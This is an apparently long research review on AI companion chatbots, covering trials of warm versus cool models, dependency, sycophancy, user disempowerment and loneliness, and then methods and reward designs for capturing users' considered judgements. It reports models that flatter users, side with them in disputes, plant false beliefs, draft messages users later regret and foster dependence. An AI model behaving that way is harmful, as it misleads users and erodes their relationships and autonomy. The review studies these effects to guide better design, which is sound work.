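The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. On average, users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher than users of the cool ones. Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the doses, and it rose faster at higher ones.

Growing attachment can be healthy even as excitement fades, as it often is in a long marriage. Kirk and colleagues were concerned because the more rewarding side of the relationship was fading too. Participants' sense that the AI understood them and was connected to them fell by 1.7 points a week, and it also fell faster with the warmer versions.

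Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to their model, so some of it may have been a reaction to the coming loss. The trial can't show whether distress would have continued to grow if participants had kept their companion.

The researchers fitted a straight line to each person's liking over time (the engagingness and likeability ratings) and another to their separation distress, then grouped people by whether each line rose or fell.

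| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked it more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more but wanted it less | 13.8% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency formation, which is a much weaker claim than a diagnosis. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by one point while her sadness rose by one point counts the same as someone who can't stop talking to the AI. The group also includes people who talked to the cool versions, so warmth did not cause all of these cases.

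Because people were randomly assigned, the researchers could measure how many cases the warm version caused. For every 23 people who used it instead of a cool version, about one more fell into this group, an increase of roughly 4 percentage points. When the researchers compared people who had emotional conversations with a warm version to people who discussed policy with a cool one, the increase was one in 11, or about 9 points. This second comparison is the closest to real companion use.

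People's reports of sadness may be unreliable, so Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra, yet 44% stayed to do it. The odds of staying were twice as high for these participants as for people who had had only one session.

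This test gives less support to the idea that warmth itself creates attachment. The warm and cool versions did not differ significantly overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

A month with a warm version also made participants more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, which may be a case of the AI influencing users' preferences.

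### No measurable benefit to wellbeing

People's growing attachment would be easier to welcome if the month-long trial had made them healthier or less lonely. The researchers gave participants standard questionnaires before and after the trial and combined the answers into an emotional health score, covering depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and a social health score, covering loneliness and social ties.

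The warm and cool groups ended with the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out anything but a small average effect. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

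Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group more likely missed a benefit than suffered direct harm, though the comparison with the one-session group was not randomized.

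The trial compared a warm AI with a cool AI, so it provides weaker evidence about how either compares with no AI. Participants also talked for only 25 to 50 minutes a week, whereas the social users in *Self-Expansion Through AI* averaged about five and a half hours. And the researchers recruited from the general population, in which many people have all the company they need, so a companion could help or harm an isolated minority without changing the average much.

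*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week randomised trial, with 981 people. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. In a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but doing so did not improve their wellbeing.

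### Ratings and regret in everyday conversations

Participants in a trial are paid to talk to an assigned model on a schedule. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead examined how people used Anthropic's Claude for their own purposes. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values.

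All three could happen to Nora in one evening. The companion might convince her that her sister despises her. It might tell her that she owes her sister nothing, and she might accept this without asking herself whether she agrees. It might also write a cutting message that she sends word for word, although she would never have put it that way.

A single transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for example, the user keeps asking the AI who is right and the AI keeps giving verdicts. They counted the harm as having occurred only when the transcript contained signs of it, such as the user regretting a message they had sent or acting on a false belief.

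Anthropic's models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for potential harm. The most common severe kind, a potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. Where there was potential for harm, signs that harm had occurred were more common among users who were strongly attached to the AI. The risk is therefore concentrated in use that resembles companionship.

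To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the thumbs-up rate in each group with the rate across all rated conversations.

| Kind of disempowerment | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
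| False beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements that aren't the user's own | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions against the user's values | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Users who came to believe something false rated the conversation highly, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Most still said they believed it, even after cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships because of it. Users gave lower ratings when they had sent a message the AI wrote for them and then recognised that it wasn't how they wanted to speak. Some told Claude that they should have trusted their own intuition.

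The table's two columns contain different conversations, so they don't compare what users think before and after reflection. The low ratings in the second column also result partly from how it was defined. The researchers identified harmful actions largely through expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret can be expected to press thumbs-down. The ratings confirm that regret shows up in feedback when users return to express it, but they don't measure how many users regret something and never say so.

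Suppose 100 people send a message that a companion drafted, and 30 of them regret it by the next morning. If only three return to the same conversation to complain, the developer's records contain 97 apparent successes. If the other 27 who regretted it gave the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, those ratings would still count in its favour. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts of actual harm as a probable lower limit.

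High ratings don't prove that users prefer disempowering replies either. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues add that the pattern could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. If Nora hates writing difficult messages and is still glad on Wednesday that the companion wrote one for her, then she endorses the delegation on reflection, even though a classifier might have marked the conversation as risky.

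### Whether a reward model corrects for this

Raw thumbs-up data might mislead a developer less if a reward model trained on more careful judgements did most of the scoring. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, for instance by asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus labelled every reply as disempowering or not.

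The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and selects the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N increases the effect of any bias in the reward model. For comparison, they calculated the results for one artificial scorer that always ranked disempowering replies highest and another that always ranked them lowest.

A simple case shows what to expect. Let s be the share of drafts that are disempowering. The chance that the winning reply is disempowering is:

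always avoids them: s^N

unrelated to disempowerment: s

always prefers them: 1 − (1 − s)^N

If half of the drafts are disempowering and N is 4, these chances are about 6%, 50% and 94%. Anthropic's reward model behaved much like the middle case, as the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially when N grew.

This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, since those favoured conversations with disempowering potential. But it also means the reward model gave no reliable protection, even though the drafts often included suitable alternatives. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the test doesn't show how often the problem arises in normal use. The labels were also imprecise, as Opus sometimes labelled two replies differently when they gave the same advice and one merely added that the user knew best.

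### Flattery and the unrepaired quarrel

A conversation of a few minutes can earn a high rating and still have a bad result. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people who ask an AI about a conflict with someone else. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of a set of online forum disputes in which readers had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong.

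Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of their actions or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the approving version relative to the disapproving one, on seven-point scales.

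| Outcome | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying stated source | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. The effect also appeared in people's letters to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. This may be partly because the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

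Nora's case is similar. If a companion told her that her sister had behaved badly and that Nora had every right to stay silent, she could rate it higher and come back sooner, yet be less likely to make the phone call she had planned for Sunday.

The experiments don't show how much of this difference comes from flattery. In the preprint of the same name, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. There was no neutral version, so some of the effect may come from the critical version pushing people to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers also deliberately chose real conflicts that were ambiguous, and nobody had established who was at fault in them, so some participants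 who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

The study also measured only immediate outcomes. Participants said what they intended to do shortly after the conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see who made peace or who came back to the AI. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that approval changes people's intentions, but the study provides little evidence about the following weeks.

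One of the experiments with imagined disputes tested warmth of tone separately from approval. Half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, but tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI instead of a person did not weaken the effect of approval, though they trusted the reply less.

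A companion can be warm without taking the user's side, but training for warmth tends to increase sycophancy too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training language models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector, sycophancy scores also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, a wider range than they used in the trial. A developer who adds warmth because users like it should therefore measure sycophancy separately.

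### Loneliness over months

According to an assessment quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas's research shows that companions can reduce loneliness about as much as interaction with another person. This is compatible with the four-week trials, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making the user less lonely a month later. The warm versions in Kirk's trial similarly improved mood early on, but the improvement shrank.

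Studies that follow people for longer are mostly observational, and lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Users whose main purpose was companionship reported lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). This association was stronger among those who used the chatbot intensively or confided in it more, although more intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing.

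Users' purpose was also hard to determine, since only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot, but 51.0% described it in words such as friend, companion or partner. The research has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents it as a warning. However, a survey taken at one time can't establish that companions made users worse off. Users with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot, and they also tended to have lower wellbeing.

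Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. People who felt more emotionally isolated than before tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a further loss of connection.

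The evidence that chatbot use increases loneliness therefore rests on a single question about isolation. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) also reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and that Folk and Dunn urged caution because their analysis was exploratory. They accounted for major events such as a breakup or a move, but something they did not ask about, such as a slow falling-out with friends, could still have increased both isolation and chatbot use.

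Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a causal comparison using years of Reddit posts. They matched people who had taken up companions such as Replika with similar people who hadn't, and compared how each group changed from before adoption to after. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* summarises the result as short-term comfort with a later risk of drifting away from important human relationships. Matching only removes differences that are visible in the posts, so a private crisis could still have led someone both to download a companion and to become more distressed.

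### Wellbeing is not the same as endorsement

Almost none of these researchers asked users about their reflective preferences. For several of the studies, the table lists the measure that came closest and the support for a causal claim.

| Study | Basis for a causal claim | When the outcome was recorded | Closest measure to a considered judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Random assignment to a level of warmth | During and after four weeks | Ratings after 20 sessions |
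| Cheng and colleagues | Random assignment to approval or disapproval | Shortly after one conversation | Willingness to make amends |
| Sharma and colleagues | None | Within the same conversation | Regret that users volunteered |
| Folk and Dunn | The order of changes | Every four months for a year | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | In one survey | Satisfaction with life |

Users might still want a companion on reflection even if it doesn't improve their wellbeing, just as they might think a novel or a football match is worth an evening without it improving their score on a depression questionnaire. If Nora knew that four more weeks of late conversations would leave her exactly as healthy and as lonely as before, she might still choose them because she enjoys them, or she might decide that the enjoyment isn't worth the lost sleep. Wellbeing data can't show which she would prefer, because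 they would be identical in both cases.

Separation distress is just as ambiguous. People are sad to finish a good book, but few wish they hadn't started it. Rising distress combined with falling enjoyment is more troubling. It would justify asking a user whether the habit still suits her, though she might say yes.

The regret in Sharma's transcripts is the closest to a reflective judgement, because the users had seen what happened after they followed the AI's suggestion, but it covers only people who noticed a problem and mentioned it. The ratings in Kirk's trial cover nearly all participants, but each participant used only one version of the model for the month. A participant with a warm companion could therefore say how engaging she found it, but not whether she would have preferred a cooler one.

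## Asking users for their considered judgement

Hardly any of the companion studies asked users what they wanted on reflection, but social media and video companies have more experience asking this. Their methods range from a line the user types at set-up, which costs almost nothing, to a paid interview. Most of the evidence comes from feeds, so applying it to companions is again an inference.

### Goals stated at set-up

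The easiest method is to ask users what they want from the companion when they first open it. Their answers record a plan made in advance. But someone who installs the app at midnight because she is lonely will answer under the influence of that feeling, so the developer should ask her again a few days later at a calmer hour. Answers will also go out of date because, as *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal et al., 2026) points out, people's goals change over months of use.

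Few people fill in settings without help. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Most of the platforms reported that only a few percent of users touched the controls over their feeds. The paper also cites an internal Meta document, which found that 0.72% of people hid the "like" counts on posts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A setting that Nora has never touched is therefore weak evidence of what she wants.

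Changing only the wording of a question can bring out a different preference. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one model to predict the "actual" answers and another to predict the "ideal" ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts and then each received one recommended article, chosen by the "actual" model, by the "ideal" model or at random. The table compares the two models in the 2,504 cases where their recommendations differed. All scores except those in the first row are on seven-point scales.

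| Outcome | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the article, whatever they had chosen, so the lower rows do not just reflect the opinions of willing readers. Participants also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the "ideal" service. But they gave all these answers in one sitting, about a single article, and the word "ideally" may have led them to give respectable answers. The "ideal" model, for example, favoured personal finance tips over a paternity scandal. On average, people who received an "ideal" recommendation reported feeling better off after reading it, which suggests they weren't only trying to look sensible,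 though that wish could have influenced this answer too.

### Delayed ratings

A delayed rating measures whether a user endorses an interaction hours, days or weeks after it. For an evening conversation, the middle of the next day is a reasonable time to ask, because the user knows how they slept and still remembers what they talked about. After a month they would know more about the consequences but would struggle to judge a single conversation.

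Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms ask users about their last session when they reopen the app. This works poorly for a companion AI because anyone who regretted the session enough to leave for good never sees the question, and a user who returns at ten at night may be just as lonely as she was the night before. A lunchtime message that reaches users outside the app avoids both problems.

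A single score for a whole evening can hide what a user thinks of its parts. Nora was glad of the half hour after eleven but sorry about the hour that followed, so she might give Tuesday three stars out of five. The developer couldn't learn from that score when the companion should wind down. It is better to ask her which part of the evening she would keep.

### Questions about regret and time well spent

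Asking people about content away from the feed, even without a delay, can reveal different preferences from those their engagement suggests. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users saw both sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

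Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent tweets, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. When the researchers re-ranked each user's twenty or so tweets by these answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Considered answers can also be biased. For example, a user might calmly ask for a companion that always takes her side against her sister.

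Small changes in wording matter as well. Workshop participants said that they rarely got answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to distinguish good from very good. A questionnaire in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asks whether people spend more time with the companion than they first intended. That question doesn't measure whether they regret it. One user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, lost track of time but did not think the chatbot had done any harm. A developer should ask separately whether Nora stayed longer than she meant to and whether she wishes she hadn't.

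Companies also have a reason to choose questions that don't measure users' considered judgement. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three questions that users answered straight after a video. A model that predicted whether users would return the next day stayed at 78% accuracy when it was given their answers to "Was this video worth your time?" Its accuracy rose to 83% when it was given their answers about how likely they were to come back for more posts like it. The researchers therefore built the question about coming back into the ranking. That suits their purpose, but a companion developer who picks questions this way will end up with another measure of engagement. The question about time may have failed the test because it measured something other than the urge to return.

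Survey answers can still improve a product on a large scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked users how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules identified a video as interesting to a user, the user agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%, and in a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. But something can match a user's interests without the user endorsing it, as Nora's midnight gossip might.

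### Limits for one's future self

A bedtime limit is stronger evidence of a user's considered judgement than a stated opinion, because setting it means giving up some freedom later. The main evidence comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), which estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

In one experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app, with any change taking effect the next day. Over twelve weeks, this group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less) than the others on six tempting apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78% still had limits that constrained their use in the final weeks.

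Allcott and colleagues also measured how much people valued the limits. Participants filled in a list of choices between keeping the feature for three weeks and giving it up for a payment, which started at $20 and fell with each row. The payment at which they switched showed how much they valued the feature, and the average was $4.20. To give the choices real consequences without paying everyone, the researchers carried them out for about one participant in 500.

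A simple version of their model shows what a limit reveals. Suppose that x minutes of use are worth ax − hx²/2 to Nora when she plans, but that in the evening she acts as if each minute were worth γ more. Leaving habit aside:

planned use = a/h

actual use = (a + γ)/h

difference = γ/h

With a = 3, h = 0.05 and γ = 1, she plans 60 minutes and stays for 80. If she sets her limit at 60, the developer learns the gap directly instead of having to infer γ from her behaviour. Habit widens the gap over time, because using the app today makes her want it more tomorrow. That is why the 22 minutes in the experiment grew to an estimated 48 minutes a day (the 31%) in the full model.

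The averages hide large differences between people. The 2026 brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. The surveys also led people through setting limits that matched the use they had called ideal, and the researchers expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Some people may have set limits because the survey suggested it. A limit on minutes also does not restrict content, and Nora could stay within hers by moving to another chatbot.

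Overrides also provide evidence of what users want on reflection. Allcott and colleagues randomly varied whether people could extend a limit immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all. If Nora still wants to continue after waiting 20 minutes, she is less likely to be acting on a passing temptation, though loneliness can easily last longer than that.

It also helps to ask Nora both when she wants to stop and when she expects to. Participants without limits or bonuses underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use. Nora may want to stop at eleven but expect to stop at midnight, and a single question about her plans would mix the two.

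### Payment to give up access

A payment question measures how much users value the companion as a whole, compared with having no access to it. In March 2026, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. Based on the share who accepted each sum, the average user would need an estimated $124.50, but the median user only about $11. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. A later round of the survey, reported in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, found that individual valuations had fallen slightly by July.

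Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, and people often answer differently when real money is at stake. *PRISM-X* (2026) used a procedure that gave participants a reason to bid what a subscription was worth to them. They talked to four AI models and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one model at random, and anyone who had bid at least its cost price could buy the subscription at that price. Suppose a subscription is worth £5 to Nora. If she bids £3 and the cost price is £4, she misses a bargain, and if she bids £7 and the cost price is £6, she overpays. But participants bid just after each conversation, when a companion's appeal may be strongest.

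A high price can also be a sign of dependence. Nora might demand $200 because the companion enriches her life or because she dreads the first evening without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimates do not account for digital addiction. The developer could ask for her price for a month that starts tomorrow and, on another day, for one that starts in six weeks. A much lower price for the later month would suggest that part of her first price reflects the companion's immediate pull, unless she has another reason to need it less that month, such as a holiday.

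Nora could refuse $100 to give up her companion and still pay $4 to have it lock at eleven, because the first choice depends on how she values all her conversations and the second only on how she values the late ones. Allcott and colleagues similarly argue that people can overuse social media and still benefit from it.

### Longer interviews

An interview can reveal why Nora endorses or regrets an evening, and whether she would still do so if she knew more. The interviewer can show her the Sunday plan next to her midnight messages and ask what she overlooked in each. This method comes closest to informed reflection, but it costs the most. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots, paid $4 for a questionnaire and $25 an hour for interviews, because interviews demand more of participants' time, effort and privacy. At that rate, 100 one-hour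 interviews would cost $2,500 before paying anyone to conduct and analyse them.

The study also accepted people whose AI relationships had ended, a group that a survey inside an app would miss. Interviews can distort the results too, because volunteers may be unusually keen or unhappy, and an interviewer who looks concerned can make a participant feel regret she didn't have before. Railton warned that merely asking someone to reflect can change what she wants.

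### Who answers the survey

Suppose a developer asks 10,000 users whether they endorse how they used their companion last week. Of these users, 60% endorse it and 40% regret it, but only 4% of those who regret it answer, compared with 8% of those who endorse it.

| | Endorse | Regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers | 480 | 160 | 640 |
| Share of answers | 75% | 25% | 100% |

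The survey shows 75% endorsement, and asking a million users would produce the same error with more apparent precision. If the response rates were reversed, because annoyed users are keener to complain, the survey would show 43%.

Companies try to correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups of users who seldom respond, as both Meta papers do. That works only if, within each group, people who endorse their use are as likely to answer as people who regret it. Suppose half of the 10,000 are heavy users, of whom 40% endorse their week, and half are light users, of whom 80% do. If 8% of those who endorse their week and 4% of those who regret it still respond, measured endorsement would be 57% among heavy users and 89% among light users. Weighting the two groups equally gives 73%, which is hardly closer to the true 60% than the unweighted 75%.

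A more reliable remedy is to follow up with a few of the people who didn't answer. Of these 9,360 people, 59% endorse their week. If the developer picks 200 of them at random and pays enough to get an answer from every one, the combined estimate will be close to 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. This small second survey improves the estimate more than tens of thousands of extra invitations would.

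### Shame, rationalisation and privacy

People who do answer may not say what they think. *Demand for Conversational AI* (Ash, Capozza and Galletta, 2026), a survey of 1,989 people, found the least interest in romantic uses of AI. Participants believed others were more interested than they admitted to being themselves, which the paper attributes to stigma. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), about a third of users reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. A user who says she regrets an evening with a companion may therefore only be embarrassed by it. If the companion itself asks, the opposite error is likely, since a user who feels attached to it may hide her regret to avoid hurting it. It is safer to ask on a plain screen with no character.

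Nora may also justify the evening afterwards by telling herself that it must have been worthwhile if she stayed so long. The developer can check for this by asking her on Sunday what would make a late night worth it and comparing her answer with the reasons she gives on Wednesday. A mismatch is worth a follow-up question, since she may be rationalising or may have learned something.

These answers concern some of the most private conversations people have. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users may disclose more in free text than they agreed to share, and that people who know researchers are recording them may behave differently. They recommend consent that users can revise during a study, and techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before it leaves the user's device. For example, each phone could report the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite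 otherwise. If 60% of users endorse their week, 55% of the reports will say so (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25), and the developer can calculate the original 60% without knowing any one person's answer. The same noise makes the data useless for adjusting Nora's own companion, so her individual answers would have to stay on her phone or under her control.

### From a week's answer to a single reply

Nora might receive 300 replies in a week and answer one question about them. If every reply is given the week's score, the one that helped her write to her sister gets the same score as the one that kept her up. Predicting the missing answers helps only a little. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real survey answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation in those answers.

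Experiments can separate causes, but small effects need many people. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a common rule of thumb is:

people in each group ≈ 16 × (spread of answers / size of effect)²

Weekly ratings are better suited to judging a consistent way of behaving than a single reply. Suppose the ratings run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If one kind of reply, used once, moves them by half a point, the developer would need about 25,600 users in each group to detect the effect. If the companion instead behaves differently all week, for instance by mentioning the user's planned bedtime every night, and this moves ratings by 4 points, 400 users per group are enough. Broad outcomes are harder to move. The workshop's participants reported that changes to a feed usually shifted measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which would take more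 than 6,400 people per group to detect.

### A schedule for Nora

The schedule below asks Nora for about two short answers in most weeks and keeps the costlier questions for rare occasions or small samples.

| When | Question | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| First Sunday afternoon | What do you want from the companion, when do you want to stop on work nights, and when do you expect to stop? | Her plan, her forecast and a limit that starts the next day |
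| 1 pm after one randomly chosen evening a week | Which part of last night would you keep: all of it, up to a certain time, or none? | A delayed rating that separates the good half hour from the rest |
| Every Sunday | Did you get any further with your sister, and do you want to change your limit? | Progress on her goal and an updated plan |
| Once a month at midnight, and again at noon | Would you like a reminder at eleven next Tuesday? | Whether her answer depends on her state |
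| Every fourth Sunday | Was this month's time well spent? The same question follows after she sees her total hours. | A longer view, and the effect of information on it |
| Every three months, for a random sample | What payment would you need to give up the companion for a month, starting in six weeks? | A rough value for access as a whole |
| Once a year, for paid volunteers and people who have left | An hour's interview | Reasons, and problems that the other questions missed |

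Nora can skip any question, and the developer records a skipped question as missing, never as approval. Each month the developer also picks a small random sample of the users who didn't answer and pays them to answer.

In the first week, the random draw picks Tuesday. At 1 pm on Wednesday, Nora answers that she would keep the conversation up to half past eleven. On Sunday she reports that she still hasn't rung her sister. The screen shows her the original limit beside Wednesday's answer. She moves the limit to half past eleven and asks the companion to bring up her sister before ten.

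## Turning the evidence into a reward

To train on Nora's answers, the developer needs a score for every reply the companion might give. Companion makers already have scores for how a reply comes across when the user reads it. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion with one reward model for empathy and another for sounding human. In emotional conversations, a reply earned a point only if it beat a middling reference reply that another AI had written. Neither reward depended on what the user thought of the conversation a week later.

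### Four designs

Suppose each possible reply has two scores from 0 to 1. The immediate score predicts how much Nora will approve of the reply tonight, and the later score predicts how much she will approve of it in a week. A developer could build later judgements into training in four main ways.

| Design | What training maximises | Data it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (1 − w) × immediate score + w × later score | Ratings given now, and enough delayed ratings to train a predictor | The immediate score dominates because the later predictions are weak |
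| Limit on regret | The immediate score, as long as predicted regret stays at or below c | Ratings given now, and reports of regret | The predictor misses some regret, or a few users bear most of it |
| Hindsight feedback | The evaluator's score after seeing real or simulated consequences | Evaluators, and a way to observe or simulate what happens next | The simulation leaves out consequences that matter |
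| Whole conversation or week | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, or one judgement of the whole | Records that link everything in the period to its outcome | Too few outcomes to show which replies mattered |

In the last row, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor.

### Weighing tonight against next week

At 11:40 pm the companion has two drafts. One is a teasing reply that would keep the conversation going, with an immediate score of 0.9 and a later score of 0.3. The other closes the evening and fixes a time to plan the call to Nora's sister. It scores 0.6 now and 0.8 later. If w is the weight on the later score, the totals are:

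teasing reply: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.9 − 0.6w

closing reply: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

With a weight of 0.2, the teasing reply wins by 0.78 to 0.64. With a weight of 0.5, the closing reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The two are equal at 0.375, and the closing reply wins at any higher weight. More generally, when one reply is better now and the other is better later, the weight has to exceed:

immediate gap / (immediate gap + later gap) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375

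This assumes that the developer knows the later scores. In practice a model has to predict them, and when it has little information, its predictions stay close to the average. If the predictions explain a quarter of the variation in later approval (a correlation of 0.5), the predicted gap will typically be about 0.125 when the true gap is 0.5. The closing reply then gets the higher reward only if the weight exceeds 0.3/0.425, or about 0.71.

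One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2. A correlation that low would shrink the gap to about 0.02 and raise the required weight to about 0.94. A developer who chose that weight would give up 15 points of immediate approval for each extra point of predicted later approval, in every conversation. That would make the companion dull on the many evenings when Nora's two judgements agree. Collecting better delayed ratings is safer than raising the weight, because it restores the gap only where one exists.

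### Predicting a slow outcome from early signals

Waiting a week for each rating would slow training badly, and waiting three months would make it impractical. Developers can avoid the wait with a surrogate model, which predicts a slow outcome from early signals. They fit the model to past users whose outcomes are already known, using what those users did in their first few days, and then apply it to new users.

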